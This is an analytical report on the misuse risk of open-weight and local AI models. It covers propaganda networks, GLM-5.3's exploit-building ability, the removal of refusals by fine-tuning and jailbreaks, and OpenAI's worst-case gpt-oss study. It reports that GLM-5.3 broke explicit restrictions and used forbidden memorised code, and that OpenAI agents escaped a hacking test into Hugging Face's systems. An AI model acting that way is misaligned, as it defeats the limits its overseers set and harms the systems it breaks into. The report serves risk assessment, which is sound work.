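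A local model saves labour, which matters most to people working alone. At two minutes a post, one person would need about 3,300 hours to write 100,000 posts, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. A team of 300 operators could do the same job in about 11 hours each. A state agency can do without the model, but it could make the campaign possible for a lone propagandist who can also get the accounts.

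Fake nude images are a worse case, because they can do serious harm without an audience. An extortionist needs one photo and a way to contact one person. The original DeepNude app was a variant of a lightweight image model, and Puri notes that copies of it still circulate. Even so, most users may prefer something easier than running a model themselves. Hughes and colleagues found forum members selling such images for about a dollar each in 2023, which suggests that many buyers could not or would not make their own. In early 2026, anyone on the social network X could get sexualised pictures of real people from the image generator Grok, without technical skill or a local model.

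These limits are also places to intervene. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, concludes that in the long run, controlling dangerous AI depends less on the models than on the other things needed to do harm with them.

### Who runs local models for fraud and propaganda

The clearest case is CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 300 fake news and political websites in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concluded that the network's operators probably write articles with uncensored 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The operators run these models on their own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund. A basic laptop could also run a model of that size.

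Using local models let the CopyCop network avoid Western AI companies, but some of its articles ended with the model's own notes about how it had rewritten the text. Recorded Future, a security company, thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. The generated articles also do little to persuade readers. Most of the American sites had only republished rewritten news, which makes them look like real outlets, and the propaganda that spread consisted largely of fake interviews and documents that influencers shared. Recorded Future believes that another Russian network, Portal Kombat, publishes more than CopyCop, but it rates CopyCop's impact as significant because CopyCop's stories regularly spread to several platforms.

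The Chinese user's reports also mentioned locally deployed models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm their use. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found almost no engagement with the campaign's posts, and the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of its accounts within days.

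Ordinary criminals seem to have used local models less, at least until the end of 2025. Hughes and colleagues studied forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 and found that members mostly used mainstream products such as ChatGPT, often through resold accounts. As these products became harder to trick, members shared ways around offline models' refusals, but described those models as worse, slower and demanding on hardware. AI had changed little except in businesses that were already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. The study covers open forums rather than organised crime, and people who had found a profitable method had reason to keep quiet about it.

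Later reports suggest faster adoption. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) cited researchers who say that high costs and restricted access are holding criminals back less than before, partly because open-weight models have improved. But many criminals buy AI as a service. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that most underground offerings rely on jailbreaks, commercial models behind a new interface, or altered open-weight models. Some sellers host models for customers who lack the hardware, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Those customers don't run models locally, so police could cut them all off at once by shutting down the seller's server.

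These sources can't show how common local use is. OpenAI sees only the people who use its own service, and it found the Chinese user because they asked ChatGPT to edit reports about work done elsewhere. CopyCop was exposed partly because it published its models' stray notes. Operators who proofread their articles and never use a commercial service would be missing from the evidence.

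## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: hacking ability in downloadable models

The fraudsters in Puri's version of the Ubiquiti case already controlled the company's email accounts. Most criminals lack the skills to break into accounts and networks, but in 2026 AI models became good enough to supply some of those skills. Anyone can download two such models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic withheld a model with similar hacking ability from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. Both GLM models are far too large to run on a gaming graphics card, so any conclusions about home computers are extrapolations.

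### From a restricted model to a downloadable one

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, and wanted defenders to have a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to give an attacker some advantage, such as control of the machine. Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 such flaws, called vulnerabilities.

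In June the US government restricted closed models further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

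Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI judged it to be probably the best hacking model with open weights. For about two weeks, anyone could download it while Anthropic's two best models were off the market. In July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, overtook GLM-5.2.

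Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It also became much better at exploiting them. Z.ai judged the result risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, during which only selected security partners could use the model's full abilities. The weights went online on 28 August, according to the cloud company Spheron.

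The delay seems to have applied only to the larger of two models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, had already been released while those of GLM-5.3 were still due. Flash also proved capable of serious hacking.

Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That is enough time to find many flaws, but someone must also fix each one, and users must then install the fix.

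### How far the GLM models trail closed ones

AISI, the British institute, tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. It first gave the model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for about ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

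The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

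These lags of 4 to 7 months compare with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since provided some evidence about this.

Much of it comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI gives partial credit for each stage. In July it scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Across all its hacking benchmarks, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion on its short tasks.

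CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" (quoted in Fasano and colleagues) and put it about four months behind the best American models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best American result, and 9.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym, against 44.4%. CAISI counted the best of three attempts, so the 61.1% is not comparable with the July figure for GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%.

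Anthropic's analysis, published on 29 September, made GLM-5.3 look stronger because it used an older model for comparison. Anthropic counted only complete exploits on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built 50 in 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview built 56 (13.7%). This difference is smaller than its standard error, which is 2.3 percentage points even if every attempt is treated as independent, so the results don't show which model is better. On another 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

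The two findings are consistent, although Vonk presents CAISI's four months as less favorable to Anthropic. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. American companies had since released stronger models, and CAISI measured the gap against those.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a longer lag, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview on that index.

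| Evaluator and test | Model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July, hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, September, combined measure | GLM-5.3 | not named | about 4 months |
| Anthropic, complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 months, from the announcement dates |
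| Epoch AI, index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The evaluators put the lag at four to seven months but disagree about whether hacking ability reaches downloadable models sooner than other abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind overall, while Epoch found a longer lag for hacking than for general ability. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for hacking, so its lag is weak evidence of how far behind a model would be without that training.

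All the American models in CAISI's and Anthropic's comparisons were tested with at least some safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers cannot use those versions. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the version that was tested. For criminals, the lag in hacking ability may therefore be shorter than the table suggests, or there may be none, depending on how often they get around the safeguards of closed models.

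### Memorised answers

Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model must plan and carry out an attack with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its failure on every attempt at the other ten fits AISI's finding that long attacks are harder for these models than short tasks.

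Irregular also planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them. The model had apparently seen much of the original code in training and could reproduce it. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code reproduced from memory contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for what the model had already found. The instructions allowed this. In separate tests that explicitly forbade it, GLM-5.3 still repeatedly wrote out memorised code word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

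Closed models also use remembered code in this way, so the comparison between GLM-5.3 and its rivals may still hold. The absolute scores are more doubtful, because a model that has memorised the clean version of a program can notice a planted flaw without being able to find one in code it has never seen. ExploitBench is less affected by this problem because it gives the model the flaw and tests only what the model builds from it. But the flaws it uses are public, and training data could include discussion of them.

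Tests on flaws that nobody knew about rule out memorization. One of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. A single session does not show how often such attempts succeed.

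In another test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox security fixes into exploits. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so a fix can appear in its source code before users get the update. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and they required only one click from the victim. Skilled humans can do the same work, and attackers have studied published fixes for years, but the low price is new. It makes each day between publishing a fix and delivering it to users more dangerous.

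### The safeguards in the weights

Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training remains in place when someone downloads the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged in August that it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model once it published the weights.

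GLM-5.2's refusal training had already proved to have a large gap. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, but it never refused when CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. The tasks' wording showed no bad intent, and building exploits is also ordinary work for security researchers.

Anthropic found that simple methods got GLM-5.3 past its refusals in 64% to 100% of attempts, with 50 attempts per method in a simulated world. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also altered a copy of the weights so that the model rarely refused, which took about 2,200 hours of computing on data-centre chips and cost roughly $4,400. The altered copy refused 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do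 this for $1,200. Other people put altered copies online within days of the release.

Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if readers conclude that open weights are dangerous. He adds that Anthropic described the model as lacking "meaningful safeguards" without mentioning the two-week delay. This conflict of interest would matter more if the only evidence came from Anthropic, but CAISI had already described the same weakness in GLM-5.2, and the model refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

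### What it takes to run them

GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. For the default version, which stores weights at 8 bits, vLLM's deployment guide *GLM-5.3* recommends a server with eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, each with 141 GB of memory. The 16-bit version takes about 1.5 TB and needs more than one such server, according to SGLang's *GLM 5.3*. At 4 bits the weights still take 372 GiB, as Hugging Face's *GLM 5.3 W4A8* shows.

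Renting is cheap by comparison. Anthropic's figures of 2,200 hours for $4,400 work out to $2 an hour per chip, so a server with eight chips would cost about $16 an hour. A criminal gang can afford that but would depend on a cloud company, so the GLM models mostly fall between closed and local models. Customers can also use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service.

GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, comes closer to running on consumer machines. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through further training of the same model. Flash is a smaller model, but Anthropic's researchers found that it can hack too. In one session, it turned a known Chrome bug into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

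Flash needs 160 GB at 4 bits, five times the memory of the top gaming card. A Hugging Face user reported running the 8-bit version at 18 tokens a second on two 48 GB workstation cards, with most of the model held in 768 GB of ordinary server memory. The same post mentions a version that stores most of the weights at 2 bits and takes about 98 GB (91 GiB). That version would fit in the memory of Apple's 128 GB laptop, leaving about 30 GB for everything else. According to the post, though, storing weights at 2 bits noticeably reduces quality on long tasks, which include hacking.

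If Z.ai's servers run Flash at 90 tokens a second, the speed listed for GLM-5.3, the eight-hour Chrome session produced at most about 2.6 million tokens. The workstation would need about 39 hours to write as many. An ordinary gaming PC would be slower, because it has two memory channels and the workstation has twelve. With 192 GB of memory, it could hold the 4-bit version and might write six tokens a second, so the same job would take about five days. That is slow for an attacker who wants to try hundreds of targets, but it would not stop one who wants a single working exploit. Nobody appears to have tried running the job this way.

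### When the same ability could fit a gaming card

None of the models scored above fits in the 32 GB of an RTX 5090, so a forecast has to start from the general lags. Models that fit on a gaming card trail the frontier by about a year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a card-sized model with similar hacking ability would arrive around April 2027. Starting from GLM-5.3 gives the same date. Large open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so card-sized models trail them by about eight, and eight months after August 2026 is April 2027. This agreement adds little support because both calculations use the same one-year estimate.

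This could happen later. The estimated year is based mostly on short questions, and the GLM models lag further on long attacks, where a small model's errors would accumulate. A developer would also have to choose to train and publish such a model.

Two things could make it sooner. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a graphics card, came within one point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index two months after GLM-5.2's release. Developers can also run GLM-5.3 on their own machines as a teacher for distillation, and nobody can cut off their access, as a closed developer could with its own model.

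The second half of 2027 is a reasonable central guess for when a model that runs on a gaming card will build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did, and spring 2027 is the early end of the range. A model at GLM-5.2's level, which closed models reached in February 2026, could run on a gaming card a few months sooner. Laptops with 128 GB of memory may get there before gaming cards, through heavily compressed versions of models like Flash. Testing Qwen3.8 27B on ExploitBench would improve this forecast more than further argument about lags.

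### Whether attacks have followed

Security researchers had been worried since June. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could privately run such a model to manage teams of hacking agents while supervising them only occasionally. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

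The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed in his newsletter *Interconnects* on 6 October. He wrote that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

The observation is fair evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If GLM-5.3 had let any amateur bring down a hospital or a bank, some would probably have done so within a month, and investigators would have looked hard for the cause. The observation is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. Investigators usually find traces left on the victim's network, which may not show which model wrote the code. If the model ran on a private server, no developer has logs to check. Criminals also need time to adopt a new tool, and victims often learn of a break-in months later.

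Another sceptical argument, from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, is based on Kimi K3's test results. In July the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 failed to run its own code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 on average. That result was out of date within weeks, because complete exploits were no longer rare when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the next leading open-weight model, in September.

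The worried side has more evidence than it had when Lambert wrote. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over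 AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, but it also fits other explanations. By then, attackers could choose among several cheap open models, and the centre's mention of resold access suggests that some attackers were using closed models through other people's accounts. Automated attacks with open-source AI agents had also begun before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Axios reported earlier in August that the security company Dream had found such agents in an attack on Taiwan's government. Reports of breaches can rise for other reasons, such as a single flaw in a widely used product.

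The British centre also said the attacks it saw were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Open models seem to be increasing the number of attacks, but the most worrying ability in the tests, building exploits for unknown flaws, has not yet appeared in the public record of real attacks. Organisations can protect themselves against most of the current attacks by installing updates promptly, but they can do little about a flaw for which no update exists.

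### Defenders who needed an open model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

The refusals happen because an investigator who wants to know what hostile code does asks much the same questions as an attacker who wants to improve it. The developer has little evidence of who is asking, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also stops some defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by letting organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. This helps those who registered before an attack, but a small company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is less likely to have done so.

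Z.ai made this its main argument for open weights. When it announced GLM-5.3, the company wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel. That is fewer than the 10,000 from Project Glasswing, though the two counts may use different standards. Glasswing shows that restricted access can also produce large benefits for defenders, but open weights are available to defenders whom no programme selected.

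Cost also matters to defenders. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A defender who runs the model privately can also keep details of a break-in, including customers' data and unrepaired flaws, from outside companies.

Attackers get the same savings and privacy, and the balance depends on who is quicker. A defender must fix every flaw that matters and get the fix to every user, while an attacker needs only one that someone missed. But only the defender can run the model on private source code before release. Epoch's Firefox result suggests that publishers of open-source software should test how quickly the same models can identify a flaw from its fix, and should get fixes to users sooner.

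A defender who lets GLM-5.3 work on a live network relies on it to stay within limits, such as leaving production machines alone. In one of Irregular's tests, where much less was at stake, the model broke explicit restrictions. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably GLM-5.3 follows restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

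## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the marginal-risk argument

People who worried about GLM-5.3 assumed that publishing its weights would let attackers do more than they already could. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued the opposite about its own release. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The numbers in the names are approximate parameter counts in billions. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model takes about 10 GB and fits on a basic 16 GB laptop. The larger takes about 60 GB, so it fits on a 128 GB laptop but not on a gaming card.

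According to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, OpenAI had postponed the release of gpt-oss because of safety concerns. OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. The company then released the models, partly because the modified version was only slightly more dangerous than models anyone could already download.

### How to estimate marginal risk

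Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add harm that those defences do not stop.
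5. Ask how easily people could adapt old defences or build new ones.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

A model adds no marginal risk at step 4 if it only explains what Wikipedia already explains, or if it writes scam emails that an ordinary spam filter catches. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full and reached opposite conclusions.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake nude images of real people |
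|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or celebrities |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long used automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and pay for bug reports | Platforms remove known images |
| Added harm | No known case of success with an open model | Users can tune a model to depict one person; documented victims |
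| Ease of defence | AI also helps defenders, who know their own systems | Nobody can stop the spread of models that run on a phone; platforms can remove tailored models and images |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

When they applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none was enough by itself to show that open models had added risk. The framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

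The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumptions in the table's last row. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 2026, so neither assumption can be taken for granted now.

Other work on marginal risk compared open-weight models with a world that had none. OpenAI asked how much risk gpt-oss would add when several good open-weight models were already available. Both comparisons measure marginal risk, but one more open model can add almost none even if open models as a group have added a great deal.

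### How OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous

Most developers had tested whether their open models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that such tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can alter. They considered an attacker with machine-learning skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. They then did that further training themselves, using OpenAI's own methods.

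OpenAI began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its performance on general tasks stayed about the same. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

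OpenAI's internal rules define a level called High capability, which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers used it as a yardstick. In biology, they also compared the altered gpt-oss-120b with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against open-weight models |
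|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
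| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The released version scored zero on the test with long answers because it always refused, so it was the wrong version to examine. The altered version beat the researchers' estimate for human experts on that test, which was 20%, but it fell short of the experts' 54% at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

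Training for hacking raised the model's score on professional hacking puzzles only slightly, by less than the margin of error. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking and came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches. Better general skill at long tasks would remove those failures without any special training.

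OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group found that an altered version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. It also reports that on most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. Only the second finding is a marginal-risk argument, and it covers only biology.

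OpenAI designed the study, ran most of it and had an interest in the outcome, although SecureBio's tests give some outside support. The researchers did not train the rival models to be harmful, so the measured gap between gpt-oss and its rivals was probably larger than the real one. But they used simple training data and software tools, so a determined attacker might have got more harmful capability out of gpt-oss.

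They did not alter or test gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Smaller models are usually weaker, but a later test of both models on software bugs showed that this is not true for every task.

### Four reasons to expect little added harm

Sceptics about local models have four separate arguments, and the evidence for them differs:

- Whatever a model can explain about pathogens or software flaws is already in textbooks, papers or on the web.
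- Attackers lack skill, materials or the wish to do serious harm, and a model supplies none of these.
- By the time an ability reaches a gaming card, defenders have had about a year to use it.
- Better closed models exist anyway, so an attacker who can get round their safeguards has no need for a local one.

### Novices with and without AI

Laboratory biology offers the best test of the first two arguments. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the volunteers worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. All could search the web, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

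Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the volunteers with AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. More people in the AI group did reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

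AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web. The researchers had experts' scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best performance the models could give.

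This result counts against the claim that a model only repeats available information. Both groups had the same web access, yet the group without AI got far fewer answers right. Finding the relevant facts and applying them to a new problem is hard for a novice, and AI made it much easier. Ten people answered most of the questions, and everyone knew whether they had AI, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

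The laboratory trial supports the argument about skill. Hands-on work remained difficult, and the trial supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, in some cases from companies that screen orders. The trial provides no evidence about people with laboratory training, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

Neither study measured intent. Very few people want to cause mass deaths, so even a large gain in ability might lead to few biological attacks. Many more people are willing to commit fraud or hack, and hacking needs no laboratory.

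Both studies used closed models from 2025. Given a lag of about a year, models on gaming cards should have reached a similar general level in 2026. No published trial has repeated the laboratory work with local models.

### The AISLE test

In April 2026, within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE reported that small open models could find some of the bugs Anthropic had credited to Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took a flaw from FreeBSD, a free operating system, and gave eight models the faulty function with some context about its inputs. All eight recognised the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b and two other models that fit on a gaming graphics card.

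The models' results differed on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The larger gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b missed it and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe. But gpt-oss-20b correctly answered a simple exercise in recognising harmless code that gpt-oss-120b got wrong, which is the reason for caution about OpenAI's choice to test only the larger model.

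After a reader's complaint, Fort also tested whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD bug had been fixed. He gave six of them the repaired function three times each, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. The smaller gpt-oss reported a vulnerability whether or not there was one, so its earlier success shows very little.

The main objection is that Fort told the models where to look. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models the whole file instead of one function. The right function was the main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. Results improved greatly when Semgrep supplied the function by itself. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about the hints in AISLE's prompts.

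Three of the five models Semgrep tested were leading closed ones, and they failed too. The result therefore suggests that finding these bugs without hints was still beyond the models generally available in April, whether open or closed. It does not show that closed models were better than open ones.

AISLE's *System Over Model* argues that a simple program can narrow down the search. The company built one that scans an entire codebase, and it reports that the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD bug using a model with 3.6 billion active parameters. The program also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This partly answers Semgrep's objection, but it makes false alarms more important. If a program scans 10,000 safe functions and the model wrongly flags 5% of them, someone has to check 500 false reports.

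An attacker can automate much of that checking by testing each suspected flaw on a private copy of the software, but a defender has to send reports to the code's maintainers, who have little time.

None of AISLE's models found the method Mythos had used to deliver its exploit, and Fort did not run the alternatives the models proposed. He wrote that the tests do not show open models finding and exploiting such a bug from start to finish. Later in the year, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at building exploits, but it is far too large to run on a home computer.

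Even if AISLE is right, its finding supports the sceptics only on marginal risk. If a laptop model could already find such bugs, the next one adds little risk, but part of a worrying ability had also reached home computers sooner than most people thought.

### Whether closed models make local ones redundant

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, arguing that attackers could get much the same help by tricking the ordinary version or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. There was some evidence for this in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that removed a closed OpenAI model's safeguards through the company's own customisation service, using ten training examples and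 less than $0.20.

That experiment used GPT-3.5, and closed models have since become harder to trick, as the failure of simple attacks on Anthropic's models suggests. As closed models become safer, the marginal risk of an equally capable local model rises, because an attacker can get more help from it than from a closed one.

Gomes adds that restricting open models would push users towards unofficial copies and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor them. This is a fair warning about bans, but it applies less to local models, because nobody can monitor what people already run on their own laptops.

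### Whether defenders gain a head start

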